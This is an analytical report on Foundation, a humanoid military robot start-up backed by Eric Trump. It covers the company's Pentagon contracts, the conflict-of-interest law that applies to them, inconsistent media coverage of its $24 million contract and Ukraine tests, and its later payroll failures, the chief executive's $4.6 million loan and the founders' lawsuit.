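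Fox Business presented the $24 million as a contract that Foundation had recently secured. The journalist Aaron Rupar then posted a clip and wrote that the president's son was "bragging about one of his companies landing a $24 million Pentagon contract". But in the remarks that Fox Business and Common Dreams quote, Eric Trump talks about China and the robots and does not mention the contract. He still publicly promoted the company's Pentagon work by agreeing to appear in a segment about the contract.

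### Approaches to officials before he joined

Foundation was seeking contacts around the administration before Eric Trump's role became public. LeBlanc met Rabbi Yehuda Kaploun, President Trump's choice for antisemitism envoy, at the Waldorf Astoria in Washington. De Boer reports that they discussed using robots to protect diplomats and synagogues, and that LeBlanc then contacted the Department of Homeland Security about border patrols.

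De Boer's undated article calls Kaploun a nominee. The Senate confirmed him in December 2025, so the meeting most probably took place that year. By the company's account, Eric Trump had not yet invested then, and the article does not mention him.

The meeting is evidence that LeBlanc could reach people close to the president without Eric Trump's help. It is also evidence that Foundation valued such contacts, a possible motive for bringing in a member of the president's family.

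When *TIME* published its article, LeBlanc was describing "very close contact" with Homeland Security about patrols on the southern border. The Independent's reprint also reports that Foundation was about to begin tests with a Marine Corps course on forcing entry to buildings, in which Phantoms would learn to place explosives on doors. Eric Trump had invested by then, but de Boer's account suggests that the border talks had begun earlier, and a military course usually takes time to arrange.

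### The border proposal and the talks with Israel

Pathak later told Fox News that the border robots would cross rough ground, map their surroundings, tell people from objects and alert human officers to anything suspicious, but would not make enforcement decisions. He also suggested using them in tunnels. According to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots at the US Border* (2026), he said that Foundation had demonstrated its technology to Homeland Security officials and was "starting to negotiate contracts" with national security agencies.

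A Homeland Security spokesperson told Fox News that the department had no pilot projects, "non-contractual agreements" or "active prime contracts" with Foundation. A prime contract is one that the government signs directly with a company, so the statement doesn't rule out work as another firm's subcontractor. It also doesn't contradict Pathak's claim of a demonstration, but it does mean that Foundation had not turned its contacts into a programme.

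The date of this exchange is uncertain. eWeek reported it on 19 August, but Wilkins dates the Fox News interview to April. If Wilkins is right, Homeland Security's denial may be from the spring, in which case it would not cover what happened over the summer.

A border contract could be far larger than anything Foundation is known to have won. The border is about 1,950 miles long, so one robot per mile at $300,000 each would cost $585 million, not counting spares to cover for robots that are recharging. Eric Trump would then have a stake in a purchase by a department whose secretary his father appoints.

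In November, Stenlund reports, LeBlanc said he had also held preliminary meetings with senior Israeli officers about supplying up to 1,000 Phantom MK-1s for use in Hamas's tunnels under Gaza. The robots would detect tripwires and disarm traps, and might later fight. LeBlanc said he had visited tunnels in Gaza with a robot in September. The company denied that Eric Trump's political connections had helped.

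At $300,000 each, 1,000 robots would bring in $300 million, but Foundation reportedly built fewer than 200 in 2026. Given the doubts about Foundation's Ukraine trials, the visit and the talks need confirmation from Israel. A sale would probably need an American export licence, so the president's administration would have to make a decision that affected his son's investment, even though another country was paying.

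### Warren's charge and what critics asked for

After the Fox Business interview, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused Eric Trump on social media of using the programme "to brag about winning ANOTHER multimillion-dollar contract" from his father's administration, The Deep Dive reported. Her post ended, "This looks like corruption in plain sight," according to Benzinga. Many reports left out "looks like" and so presented her statement about appearances as a finding.

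Ron Filipkowski, the editor of the political site MeidasTouch, objected that Eric Trump had never worked in this industry before his father became president, Common Dreams reported. Donald Moynihan, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argued that higher military and immigration spending creates "a public slush fund for friends, families, donors". The lawyer Bradley Moss advised Trump to "preserve your records", anticipating an investigation by a future Congress. None of the three offered evidence that an official had favoured Foundation.

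Warren's "ANOTHER" referred to a wider pattern. Eric Trump and his brother, Donald Trump Jr., have also backed the Israeli drone maker XTEND and the American drone companies Unusual Machines and Powerus. The Army ordered 3,500 drone motors and other parts from Unusual Machines in 2025, according to The Deep Dive, and Powerus had an Air Force contract by early May 2026. Dellinger cites a *Washington Post* count of $3.2 billion in government business won by companies after the sons invested, with another $3.1 billion in contract options. House Democrats counted $725 million in loans, grants and awards since the president returned to office. In October, ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) also reported a contract for a plant in Baltimore. Foundation accounts for little of this business, since even its advertised $24 million is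 less than 1% of the $3.2 billion.

Warren had been asking the Pentagon about the family's investments since January, when she and other senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about companies linked to Donald Trump Jr. The department replied in March that its conflict-of-interest review consists of screening its contracting employees' financial disclosure forms, according to the senators' account in *Following New Pentagon Response, Warren and Blumenthal Press Hegseth* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). This screening can identify a contracting officer who owns shares in a bidder, but not an investment by the president's son, who does not work for the Pentagon and files no form there.

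In May, after a Senate hearing, Warren sent Hegseth written questions. She asked him to justify contracts and loans to companies the Trump family had invested in, and to describe any conversations he had with the family about military contracts before his confirmation, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Following Armed Services Committee Hearing, Warren Questions Hegseth on Trump Family Pentagon* (2026).

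In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and three other Democrats asked the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to identify every award to a company tied to the Trump family and to review how officials had made the decisions (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Garcia, Blumenthal, Duckworth Urge DoD Watchdog to Investigate $3.2 Billion*, 2026). None of these three press releases mentions Foundation, though the inspector general could include it in the review.

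In June, Warren also proposed barring the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital from buying shares in companies part-owned by the families of the president and other senior officials. The ban would not have affected Foundation's awards reported so far, which are research contracts rather than share purchases.

### The replies

TRANSCEND Media Service's *War of Aggression on Iran* (2026) reports that the White House denied any conflict of interest and called the accusations a recycled partisan narrative. The summary also reports similar criticism from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat.

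Foundation's spokesperson told CNBC that Eric Trump invested in the company before becoming an adviser, and that he shared its aim of strengthening American manufacturing. This hardly answers Warren's objection that the president's son can profit from a Pentagon contract, because an investor can do that whether or not he is also an adviser.

The timing supports the company better, since Boardwalk's known awards and IHMC's Navy contract came before the company says Eric Trump invested. But that argument doesn't cover one contract that Stenlund, citing *WIRED*, reports Foundation received after Trump joined. Stenlund's article does not give the contract's date, value or agency.

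### What conflict-of-interest law covers

The main federal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, makes it a crime for an executive branch officer or employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a contract or similar matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Recommending a bidder can count as taking part, even if someone else signs. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years if the violation is wilful.

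The statute counts the interests of an official's spouse, minor children and business partners as the official's own, along with those of any organisation that the official helps to run, works for or is negotiating with about a job. It does not include adult children. This makes some sense, since a couple with young children usually shares its money, while a grown son keeps his own profits. But the rule doesn't account for parents often caring about an adult child's fortune as much as their own.

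The president is exempt for another reason. Section 202 of the same title excludes the president, the vice president, members of Congress and federal judges from the terms "officer" and "employee" in section 208. Congress added this exclusion in 1989. The Justice Department had argued since 1974 that the statute could not sensibly apply to a president, because disqualifying a president from a decision could interfere with duties that the Constitution gives only to the president.

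The following cases show how section 208 would apply to a contract with Foundation.

| Who takes part in the decision | Who owns the shares | Does section 208 forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Pentagon contracting officer | The officer, or the officer's spouse or minor child | Yes, unless an exemption or waiver applies |
| A Pentagon contracting officer | The officer's adult son | No, though an ethics rule may |
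| The defense secretary | Eric Trump | No |
| The president | Eric Trump, or even the president himself | No |

The ethics rule in the second row is part of the standards of conduct for executive-branch employees (5 C.F.R. 2635.502). Employees should step aside from certain matters if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorises them to continue. The rule mainly concerns an employee's own household, close relatives and recent business contacts. Wanting to please the president's family does not give an official such a tie to Eric Trump. The rule invites employees to seek advice about other doubtful situations, but they have to raise the matter themselves. The president is exempt from this rule too.

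The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, sets a broader standard. Section 3.101-1 has long required officials to act with "preferential treatment for none" and, as a general rule, to "avoid strictly any conflict of interest or even the appearance of a conflict" in dealings with contractors. Another section generally bars contracts with companies that government employees own or substantially own, but Eric Trump is not a government employee.

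The standard on appearances most closely matches Warren's complaint. But it binds the officials who award contracts, not a contractor's investors, and it includes no rule on whether a president's adult son creates a forbidden appearance by owning part of a bidder. A contracting officer who applied it strictly might have to reject every company the family invests in, even one with the best product.

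### Broken rules, influence and appearances

Proving a violation of section 208 would require finding an official who took part in an award to Foundation while holding a financial interest in it, either directly or through one of the people the statute lists. Disclosure forms and contract files could provide that evidence, and the Pentagon's existing check might catch the conflict, but no such official is publicly known. Eric Trump's stake, whatever its size, cannot establish a violation.

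Bribery, a separate crime, requires proof that someone corruptly gave or promised an official something of value in return for an official act. Nobody has publicly produced evidence of that either.

Officials can influence an award without breaching section 208. Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal describe the risk as favouritism by officials who hope to please the president or his relatives. Such officials need no instructions and gain no money, but they do have to know who owns part of the company. Anyone in the Pentagon could have known this after the *TIME* article and the Fox Business interview.

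Proving influence would take evidence about a particular decision: who proposed the contract, whether technical reviewers supported it, what other companies offered, and whether anyone from the White House or the family contacted the agency. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited reporting that the White House had intervened to secure a Pentagon loan for Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker linked to Donald Trump Jr. That reporting, if accurate, describes an intervention in a specific deal. Nothing comparable has surfaced about Foundation.

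The rise in Foundation's reported contract total is weak evidence of influence. NBC Bay Area's figure of at least $18 million was public by 26 February, and *TIME*'s figure of $24 million was online by 11 March. A difference in counting is more likely than $6 million in new contracts in about two weeks. Stenlund's article gives a total of more than $70 million for Foundation and a company it acquired, but does not show how much came after Eric Trump joined.

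The contract that Foundation reportedly received after Eric Trump joined deserves the closest look. If several companies competed for it, the agency's scores for their proposals would show whether Foundation earned it. If it was a Phase III award, the agency may have had no rival proposals to compare, and the contract file should instead explain which earlier research the award continued. The timing alone proves little, because Foundation was already pursuing military work and could have properly won a contract after he joined.

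It is easier to judge whether the arrangement looks improper, because that depends mostly on undisputed facts. The president's son owns part of a company that sells to the military his father commands. He holds a senior title there and promoted the company on national television while its chief executive was seeking more work from several agencies. A reasonable person could doubt that officials treat the company like any other, even if they all do.

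The best argument for Eric Trump's role is that a president's adult children have to earn a living, and that defence start-ups routinely recruit well-connected advisers such as retired generals. But unlike a retired general, Eric Trump has a father who can dismiss the defense secretary. He also chose a company that depends on government customers when his father was already in office.

Foundation could answer some of these doubts by publishing the date and size of Eric Trump's investment, the terms of his job and a list of its awards since he joined. It could also bar him from contacting officials on its behalf and let an outsider check that he complies. The spokesperson's assurance that he stays out of contract negotiations helps somewhat, but no public evidence confirms it yet.

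## How news outlets described the Trump link

Between April and December 2026, news outlets used the same few facts to tell very different stories about Foundation. Eric Trump had invested in the company and become an adviser, the company reportedly had $24 million in Pentagon contracts, and it said it had sent two robots to Ukraine. The table compares seven of the articles.

| Article | Main emphasis | Where Eric Trump appears | Who comments on his role | Company's reply to criticism |
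|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox Business, April | A race with China | First words of the headline | Trump and Pathak | No critics, so no reply |
| Common Dreams, April | Corruption | First sentence | Four critics | None |
| The Next Web, May | Tests in Ukraine | Headline | Warren and a company spokesperson | Straight after Warren's charge |
| eWeek, June | Future military missions | "Trump-linked" in the headline, his title near the end | Warren and a company spokesperson | Last sentence |
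| Dellinger in Gizmodo, July | Self-dealing and killer robots | Headline | The writer, citing House Democrats and the *Washington Post* | None on Trump |
| Jain for Reuters, July | The AMD partnership | First words of the story | The company | None |
| Wilkins in Futurism, November | Unpaid wages | First words of the headline | The writer | None |

### One broadcast, two stories

Fox Business framed its article around competition with China and illustrated it with a Chinese robot finishing a half marathon in Beijing. It identified Eric Trump as Foundation's adviser and a Trump Organization executive but did not mention that he is the president's son, which most American readers already know. Nor did it raise the question of whether that relationship creates a conflict of interest. It quoted only Eric Trump and Pathak, who both stood to gain from good publicity.

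Claims of a military robot race with China also need checking. The Next Web reported that China had shown a motion-controlled humanoid robot for military tasks at an event in Nanjing, but also that the broadcaster France 24 had exposed viral videos of a Chinese humanoid army as AI-generated.

Common Dreams covered the same broadcast as a corruption story. It quotes Phillips O'Brien, a professor of strategic studies at the University of St Andrews, who called the US government one of the most corrupt on earth. Moynihan compared the Trump brothers to Uday and Qusay Hussein, the sons of the former Iraqi dictator. None of the critics it quotes gives any information about how the Pentagon chose Foundation.

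Both outlets assumed that Foundation had just won a single $24 million contract. Fox Business treated the contract as progress in the race, while Common Dreams treated it as evidence of favouritism. A large new award made both stories stronger, so neither outlet had much incentive to question it.

Common Dreams also described the contract's purpose differently. It wrote that the deal would "see its robots deployed in Ukraine" to inspect and transport weapons, but Fox Business had not mentioned Ukraine. The Next Web describes the contracts as feasibility research on inspection, logistics and weapons handling for three US services, and reports the Ukraine tests separately. Common Dreams probably merged the two. It also described the deployment as still to come, although Foundation said it had handed over the robots in February.

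The mistake may have come from reports in The Next Web and eWeek that the US government backed the Ukraine tests. Backing could mean money, permission or introductions, and neither outlet reports that the $24 million paid for the tests.

### CNBC's May report, as others retold it

CNBC published its report on 30 May. The Next Web and eWeek both retell it in roughly the same order, starting with the Ukraine tests and later covering Eric Trump's role, Warren's criticism and the company's reply. Both put "Trump" in their headlines. Dellinger's article links to the CNBC report, and the link contains the words "humanoid robots", "Ukraine war" and "military AI" but not "Trump". This suggests that CNBC did not lead with Eric Trump, though a link often shortens or alters a headline.

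The two retellings differ on what Foundation wanted to do within 12 to 18 months. The Next Web reports that it wanted its robots on the front line with the US military, while eWeek reports that it only hoped to begin testing them with the military. Testing could take place on a base in California, so the goal eWeek reports is far more modest.

Ukrainian outlets quickly repeated the report, and some made the tests sound closer to combat. Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine* resembled the other retellings. It left Trump out of the headline but mentioned him in the first sentence, and it described the tests as logistics work in hazardous areas.

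Censor.NET placed the tests on the front line in its headline, *US start-up has begun testing humanoid robots on front line in Ukraine*, but its opening mentioned only field testing in Ukraine. Vasylchuk also placed them there in *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line*, and described Ukraine as the tester. A hazardous area is not necessarily on the front line, since Russian missiles and drones can hit a supply depot far behind it.

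Kravchenko's article for the Ukrainian site Babel was headlined *CNBC: Startup linked to Trump's son tests humanoid combat robots in Ukraine*, but it describes robots delivering and retrieving cargo. EMPR repeated the headline's claim in *Startup Linked to Trump’s Son Tests Humanoid Combat Robots in Ukraine*, citing Babel, and wrote that the company had "quietly tested" combat robots on the front lines. However, Foundation had already told *TIME* about the robots in March, and many outlets had repeated the story.

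### From investor to owner

Eric Trump owns a stake of unknown size in Foundation, and his spokesperson says he takes no part in running the company. Fox Business and Reuters both call it "Eric Trump-backed", which fits those facts. Other outlets described the family's role as much larger.

RBC-Ukraine's *Humanoid combat robots enter battlefield trials in Ukraine* (2026) describes the start-up as "linked to Donald Trump", naming the president instead of his son. On the Bulgarian site BNEWS, Бареков (2026) went further with a headline that translates as "CNBC: Trump's startup company tests humanoid killer robots in Ukraine!" Opening with CNBC's name lends authority to words that CNBC may never have used. The other outlets that retold CNBC's report describe robots carrying supplies.

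In July, the headline of Kotzer (2026), *Eric Trump Is Building An Army Of Humanoid Robot Soldiers*, presented Eric Trump, an adviser, as the builder. Few readers would take it literally, because the article appeared in the culture section of the games site Kotaku and Kotzer doubts in the next line that he could "actually pull this off". The headline from the German broadcaster ntv, *Eric Trumps humanoide Kampfroboter kommen näher* (2026), also called the machines Eric Trump's combat robots, but the article's summary correctly describes him as an investor and adviser. People who saw only the headline on a phone would have missed that description.

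The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua treated the connection itself as the news in *A startup that previously sent its robots for testing in the war*, writing that the company "turned out to be connected to Trump's son". *TIME* had reported the son's investment and role more than two months before CNBC's article.

Some coverage led with the company or its founders instead of Trump. Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) attributes its forecast, as early as 2027, to Pathak, the chief executive. A second version of the headline attributes it to a "firm testing them in Ukraine", which makes the forecast sound better founded by presenting the disputed tests as the company's qualification for making it. Headlines about the founders' lawsuit late in the year, such as Maxwell's and Focal News', lead with the founders.

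### What July's reports took from *WIRED*

Many readers learned of a *WIRED* report on Foundation through other outlets. Dellinger repeated its account of Pathak's plan to unveil something related to arming the robots, and added figures on the Trump sons' other investments. Stenlund, writing in Swedish, cited *WIRED* in reporting that Foundation had received a contract after Eric Trump joined.

Dellinger's article does not mention that contract, which matters more to the conflict-of-interest question than anything the article says about Foundation. The article still ends by asserting that the Trump family is "brazenly siphoning taxpayer money". The totals it cites show that companies linked to the sons did a great deal of government business, but they do not show how much of the money reached the family or that officials awarded it improperly.

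Jain is more careful about Eric Trump's role and attributes both his title and the date of his investment to the company. Jain covers the criticism in less detail, writing that the family's investments "have drawn scrutiny" but naming no critic and giving no reply from Foundation. The story leaves out two doubtful claims, about the $24 million and the Ukraine tests, but repeats the company's claim about helping to build 24,000 cars.

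### How $24 million became one contract

Other outlets reused Fox Business' wording with little or no new reporting. A local news site in Georgia reposted the text the same day. The radio station WIBC reworded it, changing robots "designed to breach enemy sites" to robots "engineered to infiltrate hostile locations". Breaching means forcing a way in, often with explosives, while infiltrating usually means getting in unnoticed.

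The claim also appears in a public monitor of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Pentagon Awards $24M Contract for AI-Enabled Humanoid Military Robots* (2026), presents the single award as fact. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the organisation's official views. A citation that gave only the title and the OECD's name would omit both warnings.

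By 30 May, outlets repeating CNBC's report were describing several research contracts. That day, Hoodline's *Eric Trump's Robot Army* (2026) still described a single "$24 Million Pentagon Deal", although its first sentence reports only that the company "says" it has Defense Department work. Hoodline labels the article AI-assisted.

Futurism published two accounts of the contract that conflict unless they refer to different agreements. Tangermann's September article, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, called the contract "recently signed", while Wilkins' November article described it as a result of the 2024 Boardwalk purchase.

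Tangermann also wrote that the contract was for developing robot soldiers, whereas Dellinger had written in July that the government deals were not for lethal uses. The Pentagon could pay for research on handling weapons without ordering a robot that fires them.

Some of the reported contracts came with Boardwalk and predate Eric Trump's involvement. An outlet that reports one new contract omits this history and, intentionally or not, makes the corruption charge look stronger.

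The Next Web's second article compares the $24 million with a ten-year Army contract worth $20 billion for Anduril, an American defence technology company. Foundation's total is about 0.1 per cent of that. The article also states that Foundation's contracts "are real" but cites no contract record, and Focal News found no $24 million contract with Foundation in federal spending records.

### How a company claim became a war first

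The claim that Foundation sent the first humanoids to a war is true only if its robots reached the war zone and no other humanoid had been there before them. Writing "first known" allows for an earlier, unreported deployment, but not for the possibility that Foundation's robots never arrived.

The Next Web, eWeek and Ukrinform all credited the company with the claim that the Ukraine tests were the first known use of humanoid robots on a battlefield. The Serbian article *Startup povezan sa Trump-om pravi humanoidne robote za vojsku* (2026) repeated the claim on 12 June without attribution. Another OECD entry, *Autonomous Humanoid Combat Robots Tested in Ukraine by US Startup* (2026), also presents the testing as established but does not call it a first.

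The Next Web's two articles also differ in how clearly they attribute claims to the company. The May article presents the deployment as something "the company described". The other warns that "tested in Ukraine" does not mean "deployed in combat", a distinction many reports missed, but it accepts the tests themselves as "real-world testing in a live conflict zone".

Dellinger writes that Foundation has "reportedly deployed" robots in Ukraine, then that the company "claims" they did logistics work. Foundation was the source for both claims, but the different wording suggests that journalists had established the deployment and only the task was in doubt.

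Wilkins called it "likely" the first deployment, a stronger statement than "the company says" because the writer is vouching for the claim. The article appeared on 17 November, three days after Focal News reported that Brave1 had denied any demonstration took place.

### Who asked someone else

Few outlets checked these two claims with anyone outside Foundation. A separate eWeek article reported in February that NBC Bay Area had reviewed federal contracting data. Focal News compared the company's account with spending records and reported replies from Brave1 and a journalist who had travelled with Foundation's team. Fox News asked Homeland Security about the border robots and printed its denial, so not all of the network's coverage was uncritical.

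Quoting outside experts does not always verify a story's factual claims. The Next Web quotes Bondar, Sisson and Walsh, but does not make clear whether it interviewed them or took the quotes from another outlet. All three can judge whether humanoids would be useful in war, but none of their quoted remarks confirms that two Phantoms were in Ukraine. The BBC's interviews with robotics specialists do not confirm this either, although its reporter also saw the robot and described its weaknesses.

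CNBC included Foundation's reply to Warren, but the reply did not answer her charge. Tech Times UK's *Could Robots Replace Soldiers in Gaza?* (2026) was more revealing because it included both the company's answer and its co-founder's. Foundation denied any official negotiations with Israel, while the co-founder described contacts with Israeli military officials. Preliminary meetings might not count as negotiations, but reporting either statement alone would have been misleading.

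### Reading such stories

The number of outlets repeating a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true. EMPR relied on Babel, Babel relied on CNBC, and the account of the robots' work in Ukraine came from Pathak, so the three articles amount to one source. It is more useful to find the earliest report and check whether anyone without a stake in the company could confirm the claim.

Hoodline and ntv both made larger claims in their headlines than in their articles. Wilkins' headline has a smaller error, giving the price of Pathak's house as "$4.6" without the word "million", although the article has the correct figure.

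An article's tone is not a reliable warning sign either. Both admirers and critics of Foundation repeated the report of a $24 million contract because it suited their arguments. Readers can look for an award number, a date and the recipient's name in reports of a contract, and for a named military unit or official who saw the robots there in reports of a battlefield test.

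## Missed payrolls, the chief executive's loan and the founders' lawsuit

Foundation last paid its staff on schedule on 15 October 2026. It then missed three paydays in a row, and by early December it had paid the wages owed for two of them. During the cash shortage, LeBlanc pressed Pathak to repay $4.6 million that Pathak had borrowed from Foundation the year before. Pathak dismissed LeBlanc on 25 November, and LeBlanc sued a week later. No court has ruled on the two men's accusations against each other.

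### Three missed paydays

Trouble first showed in August, when Foundation did not have enough cash for its payroll. Employees waited about two days until an existing investor provided a bridge loan, short-term money to keep a company running until a larger investment arrives. Economy Media takes this account from CNBC. The later articles *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (Faisal, 2026) and *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* (Faisal, 2026) continue the story and also rely on CNBC.

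| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Pay arrived about two days late |
| 15 October | Employees received their last pay on schedule |
| 30 October | Foundation missed payroll |
| Mid-November | It missed a second payday |
| 20 November | It told staff that their health cover had ended in October |
| Late November | It paid a month of back wages |
| 30 November | It missed payroll for most workers |

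Faisal's remark that 30 November would be the third pay cycle in a row without income suggests that the company also missed a mid-November payday. This fits the company's account. *SF Robotics Startup Founders Sue Each Other Over Millions* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed delays in three payroll periods, said Foundation had since paid two of them, and promised that everyone would eventually catch up. A month of back wages would cover two half-month periods and leave the one that ended on 30 November unpaid. The company apparently did not count the short delay in August.

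Foundation kept hiring during these months, and some of the new workers have never received their full pay, according to people familiar with the company. The same reporting includes an allegation that human resources staff warned workers they would lose their jobs if they filed wage complaints with the state. California law prohibits employers from firing someone for filing such a complaint.

Foundation told employees in a memo on a Friday evening that they had lost their health cover. It blamed the disruption on Rippling, the firm it had used to run its payroll and benefits. Rippling told CNBC that it warns and then drops clients that cannot meet their payroll and benefits obligations for several months. Foundation wrote in the memo that it had last run payroll through Rippling in October, which fits Rippling's account better than Foundation's, since a company that cannot pay its staff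 would stop running payroll.

Because the cover ended retroactively, anyone who had seen a doctor in early November was uninsured at the time. Foundation offered November cover under COBRA, a federal law that lets people keep an employer's health plan at their own expense, and promised to refund the premiums. Employees who accepted had to pay the premiums up front, while the company already owed them a month's wages.

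### The loan for the house

In October 2025, a company with Pathak as its only principal bought a house in Sausalito, near San Francisco, for $4.6 million. The price equals the reported size of Foundation's loan to him, so Foundation appears to have financed the entire purchase.

Accounts differ on the date of the loan. Economy Media gives 2024. Pathak dated the agreement to August 2025 in an email to staff quoted in Reuters' *S. Korean firm plans $150 mil. lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker* (2026), and LeBlanc's complaint gives the same month. Because Pathak and his accuser agree, and the house purchase followed two months later, 2024 is almost certainly a mistake. The later date also makes the loan a smaller share of the company's funding, at 22% of the roughly $21 million it had reportedly raised by then.

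Pathak was Foundation's only director in August 2025 and authorised the loan in that capacity, according to court documents cited by Focal News. A company's directors approve its large commitments, so he could approve the loan himself. He also held most of the shares, so the other shareholders could not have outvoted him to elect a second director. Lead investors often ask for a board seat, but Tribe Capital evidently did not have one by then.

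A loan like this is not illegal in itself. Federal law bars publicly traded companies from making personal loans to their executives, but Foundation is private. Delaware law, which appears to govern the company, allows loans to officers when the directors judge that the loan may benefit the company. At Foundation, the borrower made that judgement alone. If someone challenged the loan, a court would probably ask whether its terms were fair to Foundation, which depends on the interest rate, the repayment date and any security. Those terms should be in the paperwork that LeBlanc says he requested.

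Pathak called it a short-term loan, according to CNBC. When he dismissed LeBlanc, it was 15 months old.

LeBlanc alleges that Pathak did not disclose the loan to investors and left it out when the company discussed its debts during fundraising. Foundation's attorneys say that the loan was legal and that investors had been told. Economy Media also notes reports that existing investors knew about it. Both sides could be partly right if Pathak told existing shareholders but not prospective ones. The documents he gave to prospective investors in 2026 would settle whether he told them.

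Wilkins connects the two events by writing in a headline that Foundation failed to pay its employees after Pathak bought a mansion with company funds. Pathak told staff that the loan "had no relationship to the current cash situation". He is right that 14 months passed between the loan and the missed October payroll, and a company can run out of money in that time for many other reasons. But repaying the $4.6 million would still have helped. If an employee costs Foundation $150,000 a year on average, its staff of roughly 80 costs $1 million a month, so the money would have covered them for more than four months.

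In meetings with employees, Pathak also said that he had invested his own money in Foundation and drew only a nominal salary. If he invested more than $4.6 million, he has still put more into the company than he has taken out.

### LeBlanc's lawsuit

LeBlanc filed his complaint against Foundation and Pathak in Los Angeles County Superior Court on 2 December. He calls Pathak a "serial fraudster" and accuses him of misleading investors about the loan. One section is headed "Pathak treats Foundation's money as his own". These claims, like the rest of the complaint, are allegations.

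LeBlanc's central claim is that Foundation retaliated against him for whistleblowing. He says that before Pathak fired him, he raised concerns with the board about the missed payroll and the house, and asked Foundation's in-house counsel for the loan documents. California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, even if they report it only inside the company, and failing to pay wages on time is illegal. LeBlanc would have to show that his complaints contributed to his firing. Foundation would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway, so its evidence about his spending will be important.

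LeBlanc's claim of wrongful termination concerns the reason Pathak gave for firing him. Pathak's letter accused him of "embezzlement, misappropriation or fraud" but named no specific incident, according to Business Insider's account of the complaint, which Faisal relays. LeBlanc denies the accusations and says Pathak fired him under false pretences. He also says the firing put his equity at risk. At many start-ups, an executive dismissed "for cause" can lose shares or options that he would otherwise keep.

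His claim for unpaid wages should be the easiest to check. The company has acknowledged late payrolls, and payslips and bank records would show what it owed him as president. California requires employers to pay employees everything they are owed on the day they are dismissed.

LeBlanc is also suing for defamation over the accusation that he stole from the company. His claim fails if the accusation is true, so the court may examine the same spending records that Foundation relies on. On 7 December, Foundation announced that it had dismissed LeBlanc for cause after an internal investigation into "documented conduct". LeBlanc had sued five days earlier, so his claim must be based on earlier statements.

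LeBlanc also disputes that Pathak had the power to dismiss him. According to NBC Bay Area, as reported by Maxwell, LeBlanc argues that his removal required a unanimous board vote, including his own. Pathak's attorneys say the dismissal was legally justified.

LeBlanc's argument assumes that he was a director. CNBC reported in mid-November that Pathak was the only director, and Faisal repeated this after the lawsuit. If that is right, LeBlanc had no vote, and his complaint to the board about Pathak went only to Pathak. However, Focal News writes that Pathak was the sole director "in August 2025", so LeBlanc could have joined the board later without reporters learning of it.

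If LeBlanc did join the board, the demand for unanimity makes more sense. Delaware law requires every director's written consent when a board acts without a meeting, and even at a meeting, a majority of a two-person board is both directors. Foundation's bylaws and any record of LeBlanc's appointment would show whether he had a vote.

### What the company accuses LeBlanc of

Foundation's attorneys say LeBlanc used the company's money, employees and other resources to promote himself, his recently published book and a competing robotics company he had founded. They cite more than $63,000 in company charges over 16 days, including about $12,000 in airfare and a $12,384 Airbnb stay. They also allege he charged $1.4 million without providing itemised receipts or a documented business purpose. Some of this spending reportedly occurred while Foundation was struggling to make payroll.

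These allegations have not been tested in court either, and LeBlanc denies wrongdoing. The travel costs are weak evidence by themselves. LeBlanc was the company's main salesman to armed forces and says he took a robot to tunnels in Gaza in September, so he had reasons to fly. If the Airbnb stay lasted all 16 days, it cost $774 a night, which is extravagant for one person but ordinary for a team of four or five. The dates and the names of the guests would be more useful evidence than the total.

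The $1.4 million is harder to dismiss because of its size, nearly a third of Pathak's loan. A company president who spends that much should be able to explain most of it, though a missing receipt does not show that a purchase was personal. Foundation's controls were evidently poor if he could run up $1.4 million in unexplained charges before anyone stopped him. The company was still looking for a permanent chief financial officer when it published its accusations.

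The allegation about the rival company could be the most damaging, because corporate officers owe their company loyalty and using its staff to build a competitor would be a serious breach. Maxwell's account does not name the rival. The seriousness of the allegation would depend on what the rival makes, when LeBlanc founded it, and whether Pathak knew or Foundation consented.

Foundation does not appear to have filed its own suit. Maxwell's headline refers to the founders suing "each other", but the article describes only LeBlanc's lawsuit and attributes the company's accusations to its attorneys. In its December release, Foundation wrote that it was "confident in its defense" and mentioned no claim against him. It may still bring one, as companies often file counterclaims when they respond to a complaint. In California, a defendant normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

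On 30 November Foundation dismissed the four Los Angeles employees who reported to LeBlanc, and Pathak said the company was moving their work to San Francisco. Faisal reported in December that Sethi, the third founder, had also left, but gave no date or reason. Pathak is therefore the only founder still at the company. Tribe Capital, Sethi's firm, remains an investor.

### Debts to suppliers and former staff

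LeBlanc alleges that Foundation owes about $7 million to vendors and other creditors. That would be a third of the roughly $21 million the company has reportedly raised, and more than Pathak could cover by repaying his loan.

Baro Studio, a South Korean manufacturer, sued Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court in August, months before LeBlanc went to court, for $1.25 million in unpaid manufacturing costs. In 2025 Foundation had ordered $2.2 million in components from Baro for a plan to build 100 robots. If the order covered all 100, Baro's parts alone cost $22,000 per robot, more than the $20,000 that Foundation hopes an entire robot will eventually cost.

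Focal News reports that the judge has already ruled, apparently in Baro's favour. A full trial within four months would be unusually quick, so the ruling is more likely a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond, or a preliminary order such as a freeze on some of Foundation's assets. Either would support Baro's claim, but a preliminary order would not finally decide how much Foundation owes.

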